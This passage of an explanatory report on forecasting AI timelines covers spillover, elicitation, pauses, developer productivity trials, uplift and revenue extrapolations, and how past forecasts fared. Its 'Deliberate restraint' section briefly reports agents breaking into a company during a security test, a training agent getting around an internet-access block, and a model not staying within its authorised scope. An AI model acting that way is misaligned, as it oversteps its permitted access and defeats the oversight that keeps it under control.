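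How long messy work will lag depends on *spillover*, meaning how much training on checkable tasks improves a model at everything else. Suppose a messy job needs five more doublings of some ability, and that ability doubles every four months on checkable work such as coding. With the same progress on coding, the job is 20 months away if each of those doublings brings a full doubling on messy work, but almost seven years away if each brings only a quarter of one.

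Some evidence suggests that spillover is weak. Greenblatt finds that models' judgment improves much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks, and that good judgment in one field doesn't transfer well to another. He suspects that judgment comes mainly from pretraining in fields where companies don't train heavily, and he thinks pretraining is progressing two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. Patel takes the custom exercises for browsers and spreadsheets as a sign that the companies don't expect much spillover either. But a company might sensibly train a model to use a browser so that every copy has the skill, even if each copy could have learned it alone. Wiblin says that AI companies may know from their own experiments how strong spillover is but haven't published the results.

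Spillover matters less if coding alone can speed up research enough. Automated researchers might then find a better way to train AI, making it good at messy work even if today's training never spills over.

### Poor elicitation

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do. When Greenblatt began trying to automate safety research, Opus 4.5 kept skipping large parts of the task. Better prompts and a scaffold that coordinated several agents fixed much of this without changing the model. Someone who had tested Opus 4.5 with a simple prompt would have attributed the problem to the model instead of the set-up.

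Part of the sudden improvement in late 2025 may have had the same cause. *November Inflection* (2026) describes the turning point as Opus 4.5 combined with Claude Code, and Karpathy complained in a December post that he could be ten times more powerful if he properly put together the tools that had appeared over the past year. If so, models could already do more before December than most people were getting out of them.

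Budgets also limit how well a model can perform. According to Wiblin, a Redwood Research analysis found that AI completes METR's tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost. An employer could therefore run a model for about 30 times as long before it cost as much as a person. He expects the extra time to bring a single jump in performance, not a faster trend, and notes that the jump isn't always large.

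If poor elicitation is the cause, the same model should do much better with a better scaffold, which researchers can easily test. Greenblatt tried several prompts and scaffold settings on his large projects, and the results changed surprisingly little. He thinks better scaffolds could make a moderately big difference on METR's tasks, but that most of the gap between those tasks and easily checked ones comes from the tasks themselves and from real limits in the models. He expects scaffolds to matter most when a task would fill at least a third of a model's context window.

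A poor result that a better scaffold would have reversed is no reason to move a timeline later, and may be a reason to move it slightly earlier, because the model is more capable than it looked. But the forecaster shouldn't also assume a steeper trend unless scaffolds keep improving.

### A commercial choice

Companies don't always release the most capable model they could build, and GPT-5 is the main example. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, argues that OpenAI built it for ordinary users, about 98% of whom paid nothing. It was fast and cheap, hallucinated less, and adjusted its reasoning time to each question. Because it answered so quickly, he guessed that OpenAI had based it on something smaller than GPT-4.5, its largest model. Under OpenAI's old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed ten times the effective computing power of GPT-4.5, and he didn't think the company would have enough hardware for that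 until the end of 2025.

Suppose a forecaster wonders whether making models larger has stopped improving them much. She considers two cases: OpenAI built GPT-5 as large as it could, or it tried to keep costs down. If returns to size have diminished, she thinks GPT-5 was 90% likely to be only a modest improvement in either case. If they haven't, she thinks a modest improvement was 20% likely in the first case and 80% likely in the second. If she knows that OpenAI built the largest model it could, the modest result therefore favours diminishing returns by 4.5 to 1. If she knows it was keeping costs down, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1, and she should hardly update.

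But the choice can itself be evidence. If OpenAI had expected a much larger model to be much better, it might have found the money for one. In an August 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt took the apparent lack of a much better pretrained model behind GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining. Wildeford left both possibilities open.

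Claude Mythos Preview later made the pessimistic reading less likely. Wiblin reports a rumour that it was about five times as large as Anthropic's previous Opus models, and it scored above the trend on Anthropic's own index. It also cost more to run, as expected if companies had been limiting model size because of the price.

Cost can't fully explain GPT-5's ordinary results. OpenAI's demonstration of o3 in December 2024 led some people to expect extremely fast progress from reinforcement learning in 2025. Wildeford argues that if they had been right, GPT-5 would have been a leap even without a larger base model, so its results are strong evidence against that view. He kept his own median of 2033 because GPT-5 performed roughly as he had expected. He had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, and METR's measurement fell well within his margin of error. Greenblatt did lengthen his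 timelines in August 2025, but he told a reader of Redwood Research (2025) that most of his update came from the year's other evidence.

### Deliberate restraint

In 2026 companies also slowed their own work for safety reasons. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

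OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got around a block on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that the company was pausing all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters (2026) then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

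By November OpenAI had released a more capable successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the lack of a release in October didn't mean that the company had run out of ways to improve its models.

Short pauses barely change measured horizons, so they can't explain a year without growth. If horizons double every four months, losing two weeks makes the next model's horizon about 8% shorter than it would have been, which is far less than the error on any one estimate.

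A longer pause could badly mislead a forecaster who mistook it for slower progress. Suppose horizons double every four months, but companies stop for half of one year. Horizons then double 1.5 times that year instead of three times, so the doubling time appears to be eight months. If the milestone is eight doublings away after the pause, she will predict a wait of 64 months instead of 32. Counting the pause itself, her forecast treats a six-month delay as a 38-month one. She should leave out the paused months when she estimates the pace, then add any further pauses she expects to her dates.

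Further pauses are hard to predict. Wiblin notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they want to be able to carry out a coordinated pause. Greenblatt's 2026 forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI, which he admits may be a mistake. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give different dates because only one has allowed for deliberate slowdowns. A pause at a single company may delay the milestone very little, since its competitors can carry on and its own researchers can work on other things.

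Companies may also hold back because of a technical problem. If a company can't make a model stay within its instructions, it can't safely let that model run a research programme, however capable the model is. Greenblatt says that even ordinary misbehaviour, such as stopping before the work is finished, makes him much less productive. If companies keep having to stop as models get stronger, the delays will add up, and timeline forecasts will need to include the difficulty of controlling AI as well as the difficulty of building it.

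### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can rule out some causes directly by running last year's model with this year's scaffold, comparing models of different sizes and prices, and finding out whether a company was training at full speed. A missing capability is harder to establish, because even if all these checks fail to explain an obstacle, more training may still remove it, as happened with the obstacles to coding agents.

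Usually some doubt about the cause remains, and the forecast should reflect it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a poor result reveals a missing capability, which would delay the milestone by five years, and an 80% chance that it has another cause, which would delay the milestone by three months. The average delay is about 14 months, but she should expect the actual delay to be either three months or five years. She should therefore give more probability to much later dates and leave her most likely date almost where it was.

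| Cause | Predicted next result | Effect on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Missing capability | Larger models and better scaffolds fail in the same way until someone makes a discovery | Much later and less certain for milestones that need the capability |
| Weak training signal | Fast gains where AI can check its own work, slow gains elsewhere | Little change for coding; later for messy work, depending on spillover |
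| Poor elicitation | The same model does much better with a better scaffold or a larger budget | Slightly earlier, once |
| Commercial choice | A larger, more expensive model does much better, or the same ability gets cheaper | Little change, unless the company chose a small model because larger ones had stopped paying off |
| Deliberate restraint | Progress resumes at its old pace after the pause | Later by at most about the length of the pause, or by more if pauses recur |

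## Trials and records of AI in real work

Agent tests measure what AI can do by itself, but most AI still works alongside people. To find out how much it helps them, researchers time people at work or study records of what they have produced. Forecasters can use the results to check test scores and to estimate *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. Some now extrapolate uplift to predict when the automated coder will arrive.

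### The trial that found a slowdown

METR ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. The researchers decided at random whether AI could be used for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

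Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best, and they complained that it lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up about their projects. Inexperience with the tools probably didn't cause the slowdown, since programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the rest.

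In July 2025 a forecaster could fairly have concluded that test scores overstated how much AI helped experts with code they knew well. She should also have stopped trusting programmers' own estimates of their speedup. These programmers thought AI saved them 20% of their time, which would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast as without it. They actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by almost half.

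The METR trial didn't show that AI slowed programmers in general. A year earlier, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had found that 96 Google engineers completed a set task about 21% faster with AI, although the estimate was imprecise. The METR trial also measured uplift only once, so it couldn't show that AI was improving slowly. Becker and colleagues reported early signs that agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation and tests. If so, a fairly small improvement in the models could turn the slowdown into a speedup.

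### When programmers won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The programmers completed more than 800 tasks using newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. METR published the results the following February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
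| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks these figures probably understate how much AI helped. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

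Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time for 30% of them by two thirds and for the rest by 4%. AI then saves 23% of the programmer's time overall, but if the programmer submits only the rest to the trial, it will find a saving of 4%. METR thinks the bias is limited, since most programmers and tasks seem to have been unaffected, but it can't say how large it is. Programmers who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how long any one task took.

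By February 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the slowdown had probably ended for programmers like these. But she had little evidence about how large the speedup was, because both new intervals include the possibility of no effect.

The refusals are some evidence of a real speedup, but they don't show how large it is either. METR attributes them mainly to higher expectations of AI, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. Some programmers in that trial said AI made their work less tiring, a good reason to keep using it even if it saved no time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people had less reason to agree to work without AI.

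### More code than finished software

Records of ordinary work cover far more people than a trial can, but it is harder to tell from them whether AI caused the changes they show. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. It did not limit how much engineers could spend on AI.

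The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average engineer produced 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Some of that increase may not have come from AI, so He and colleagues compared each engineer's output before and after adopting AI with other engineers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI found average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

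The engineers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests doesn't measure how useful the changes were or how much extra work they created for reviewers, whose load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is mildly reassuring, but damage to the code that builds up slowly might not have appeared yet.

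AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. METR's first trial used old, large projects, so both results are consistent with AI helping less on such projects.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared people who had adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. Adopting all generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of *commits* (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. The number of new apps also rose in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

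Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two is 0.25, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, the output of a stage is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

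where *X* is the output of the previous stage and *L* is human effort. Doubling the amount of code raises *Y* by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. The loss then repeats at each later stage.

The effect across all programmers is smaller still, since many use AI little or not at all. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a trained classifier to recognise AI-written code. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions (small units of a program) in American Python code but had raised total output by just 3.6%. A forecaster who hears that AI writes most of a company's code should therefore ask how much more work the company finishes.

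### Open-ended research

Research at AI companies matters more for timelines than ordinary software development does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' findings weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

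The agents, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. The authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and later spent less than half their model budget. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the authors, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold failed in much the same ways.

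The authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were too poor for that to matter. The study is also weak evidence of how often agents fail, because it used only two questions. Agents that could answer 30% of such questions well would still fail both about half the time. The study is better evidence of what goes wrong, because the agents wrote working code throughout but kept making poor decisions about what to do with it.

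Suppose a research project takes 40 days: 10 to write code, 20 to run experiments on the available computers, and 10 to choose the experiments and interpret them. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 31 days, so research is about 1.3 times as fast. Researchers could use the time saved to plan more experiments, but those would have to wait for the same computers. AI can ease the shortage of computer time if it finds experiments that need less of it or abandons hopeless ones early. Both require judgement, which is where the agents in this study were weakest.

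### What AI companies measure inside

AI companies can measure their own research much more closely than outsiders can. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. At about the same time, the system card for its Opus 5.5 model estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5 but did not establish a sustained doubling, according to thezvi.

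The first figure doesn't necessarily imply a much bigger change than the second, though it seems to. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's overall contribution could be larger, because it also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, if it leads mostly work that was never holding the research back.

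METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supersedes the September estimate. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic itself acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. Thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A forecaster who treated the lack of a doubling as evidence for long timelines should now reverse that update.

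OpenAI's figures look much less impressive. In September, Naam read the company's data on real research tasks as showing roughly no growth in the length of task its models could complete. In November, Naam found that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal work had grown from June to October, but far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

Both companies' figures could be right, because a model can improve quickly on an index and still fail on long, messy projects. The indexes also differ. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's includes more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, where mathematics has more influence on the top scores. Naam used little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so the gap could also reflect a difference between the companies.

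Even a real speedup from AI may not keep building on itself. In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so. METR's report on Anthropic came later, but a doubling of pace doesn't refute his estimate, since progress can be twice as fast without continuing to accelerate.

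### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project used to forecast when the automated coder would arrive mainly from time horizons, but its forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods based on uplift and revenue in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They prefer uplift because it is easier to say how large a speedup an automated coder would bring than how long a horizon it would need.

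They extrapolate uplift minus one, which is the *extra* speed from AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting 1 makes the quantity start from zero. If it doubles every *d* months, the wait until uplift grows from its present level *U* to the level *U\** that an automated coder would bring is

$$T = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U^{*}-1}{U-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at AI companies, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. (This is the output of a simple formula, not the group's full forecast.)

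| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings left | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |
| The threshold is 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The estimates of 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's second trial, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees in April 2026. The resulting dates are more than two and a half years apart, so the method depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well. The threshold matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32 delays arrival by only four months.

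The doubling time is also uncertain. Uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it further to 5 months, partly because he respects Lifland's and Greenblatt's views.

Lifland and colleagues accept that the employees probably exaggerate, but argue that this wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration were growing. That is true if people always overstate the extra speed by the same factor. But if they overstate their total speed by almost half, as METR's programmers did, a reported uplift of 1.25 was really a slowdown, and a reported uplift of 4 was really about 2.7. The extra speed then started below zero, so it has no doubling time. AI companies could reduce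 this uncertainty by running trials on their own staff, though some employees might also refuse to work without AI.

### Adoption lags behind capability

Companies can take years to make use of what AI can already do. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months in 2025 and 2026. Programmers adopted it much sooner. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of them said they used it every day.

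Even enthusiastic users take time to benefit from AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers' output rose by about 12% when they adopted AI, then kept rising for months. By one estimate, it was 1.51 times its old level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. Learning doesn't account for all of that delay, because Anthropic released better models in the same period and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per engineer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

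Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that nothing companies achieve in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, because real use depends on more than capability. If he is right, adoption is likely to be slow whether AI is improving quickly or slowly, so forecasters should infer little from slow adoption about what AI will be able to do. This is especially true of the automated coder milestone, which doesn't have to wait for banks and hospitals to reorganise because AI companies can use their own models before anyone else.

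### Revenue and the case for decades

Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers rarely keep paying for AI that doesn't help them. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. They extend that relation to the revenue they think a company would have on building an automated coder. That revenue figure is a guess, and the relation could change, for instance if a company shifted computers from research to serving customers. The forecast also depends on how fast revenue is expected to grow. A further twentyfold rise would take 1.3 years if revenue grew tenfold a year, 1.9 years if it grew fivefold and more than 4 years if it only doubled.

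Ege Erdil used revenue to argue for much longer timelines in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI. His milestone is the automation of all remote work, meaning any job that can be done from home. People in the United States earn about $7.4 trillion a year from such jobs, and he estimates the worldwide total at about $20 trillion. He calculated that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level in 7 or 8 years under simple exponential growth.

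Erdil expects AI's growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since. If AI's growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, remote work is about 20 years from full automation. He gave full automation within 10 years a 30% chance.

Nvidia's growth rate was already falling when Erdil wrote, but it has since risen again. Fortune reported in August 2026 that quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier. From that level, revenue would have to double 5.7 more times to reach $20 trillion a year. At one doubling a year, that would take until spring 2032, close to Erdil's original extrapolation. If the next doubling takes a year and growth then slows as he expects, it would take about 16 years. So the case for timelines of decades depends mostly on a lasting slowdown, and the slowdown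 Erdil saw in 2025 has reversed for now.

One reader of the essay objected that Nvidia's revenue is a poor measure of automation because it reflects what companies spend on AI rather than what they get from it. Erdil's second argument relies less on sales. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaces, because it still learns less efficiently than people and its speed advantage shrinks on more demanding work. He projects that the world's data centres will pass the combined computing power of all human brains in about 20 years. He admits it is unclear whether AI will need more or less computing power than a brain.

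Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly because he doubts AI can speed up its own development before it has automated much of the economy. He thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, and that extra AI researchers would soon run short of computing power and data. He gave only a 10% chance that, within a decade, AI's algorithms would improve ten times faster for several months without much more computing power. Anthropic's doubling is far short of that, but it came while most remote work was still beyond AI, so it counts somewhat against his view. Nvidia's revenue will test his forecast of a slowdown more directly. If he is right, its third doubling from now should take about two years.

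## Earlier surprises: how past forecasts compare with what happened

Erdil's forecast will take years to test, but the dates for many shorter-term forecasts have already passed. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, while the best-known promises about self-driving cars were years too early. A forecaster who sees a slow result could cite the first record to dismiss the result or the second to treat it as typical, so it matters how far each record applies to her forecast.

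### The first scored forecasts

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest for professional superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. They forecast AI progress on two hard benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), progress was much faster than they expected, and they underestimated it again in a follow-up contest for 2023. AI experts did worse in a mid-2022 survey, which asked machine-learning researchers when AI would write a high-school history essay, or answer easily googled questions better than an expert. They expected both to take years, but ChatGPT came out a few months later.

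The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 recorded exact probabilities. It had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts in fields such as AI and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer. These are the chances that participants had given to what AI went on to achieve, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

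| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

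Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress than occurred.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about the state of AI at the end of the year. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

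| Question, for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
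| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, though some of them had help from the results of OpenAI's o3 model. Those results, announced in December 2024, had already raised the top scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasters did worse on the last two questions, overestimating public concern by a factor of about three and expecting only about half the actual revenue. The survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date, but even from the true figure of about $6.4 billion, threefold growth, the top of many respondents' range, would have given only $19 billion.

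The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high partly because some of the benchmark's problems are flawed. Epoch AI doubted this at first because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every problem correctly might still have scored below the forecast 88%.

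Forecasts for the end of 2026 have done worse. In August 2025, Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. In October 2026 he scored his own forecasts and other people's, and concluded that almost everyone, including him, had expected slower progress than occurred (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra reached the same conclusion about her January forecast only a month after making it (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

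| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Value | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (median LEAP expert) | 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| 80% time horizon (Todd) | 6 hours | Todd thinks it is on track |
| 50% time horizon (Cotra) | 24 hours | At least 16 hours by May; year-end figure still to come |
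| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the leading AI companies (Todd) | $225 billion | Not yet known; Todd thinks it may be too high |

The direction of some of these misses is more certain than their size. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. But the best score on the old problems was already 40% at the end of 2025, so Todd's forecast of 32% was too low either way.

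The LiveCodeBench Pro result is based on only 15 hard problems, as a reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 then solved five (33%), the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030, but only two of those five had not been solved by any model before. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025.

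Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might be speeding up, and put her middle 60% between about 15 and 40 hours. Then in February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She didn't take that number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if the horizon was still measurable by then.

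Mathematics produced the largest apparent surprise, though also the least settled one. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems chosen in 2000, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the LEAP experts were more optimistic, with a median 60% chance by 2040, although their question also counted AI that only "substantially assisted" with a solution. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

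In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it claimed solutions to hundreds of lesser open problems. Mathematicians haven't validated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd says that could take several years. Until they do, a forecaster should treat a 28-year miss as likely but not established.

### Promises that ran late

Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves without supervision within a year or so. His 2015 forecast meant this would happen by 2017 at the latest.

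AI company leaders have also predicted progress too early, but by much less so far. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code by some time between June and September, and essentially all of it by about March 2026. In late 2025 Greenblatt concluded in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that the first forecast had failed, though with some complications. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave a lower figure, over 80% of the code the company merged in May. By that figure, even Anthropic probably missed the 90% forecast by more than eight months.

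A forecast that AI will write a large share of code can come true without AI speeding up programmers much. Greenblatt notes that when AI already wrote a good share of Anthropic's code, employees estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

Anthropic's main forecast isn't due yet. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for weeks. Greenblatt gave this forecast a 6% chance of coming true. He would count it as wrong if, by July 2027, AI still couldn't do things like fully automate AI research.

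Greenblatt also worked out the intermediate steps if Anthropic was right. AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times in June and five times in September, then replace them entirely by December. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speedup in August is far behind that schedule. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speedup in April, which is ahead of it, but programmers have overestimated their own speedups before. Although Greenblatt was sceptical of Anthropic's date, one of his own forecasts was too slow. He had extended METR's trend to time horizons of 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached both by May.

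In 2023 Amodei said that it might take two or three years to build a model that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. That is a much lower bar than powerful AI, though critics accuse him of always placing human-level AI two or three years away. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027, and people could disagree about what counts as "most".

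Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who took their "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. But this rule comes from a period of fast progress, and it wouldn't have helped with forecasts of self-driving cars.

### Whether the errors depend on the subject

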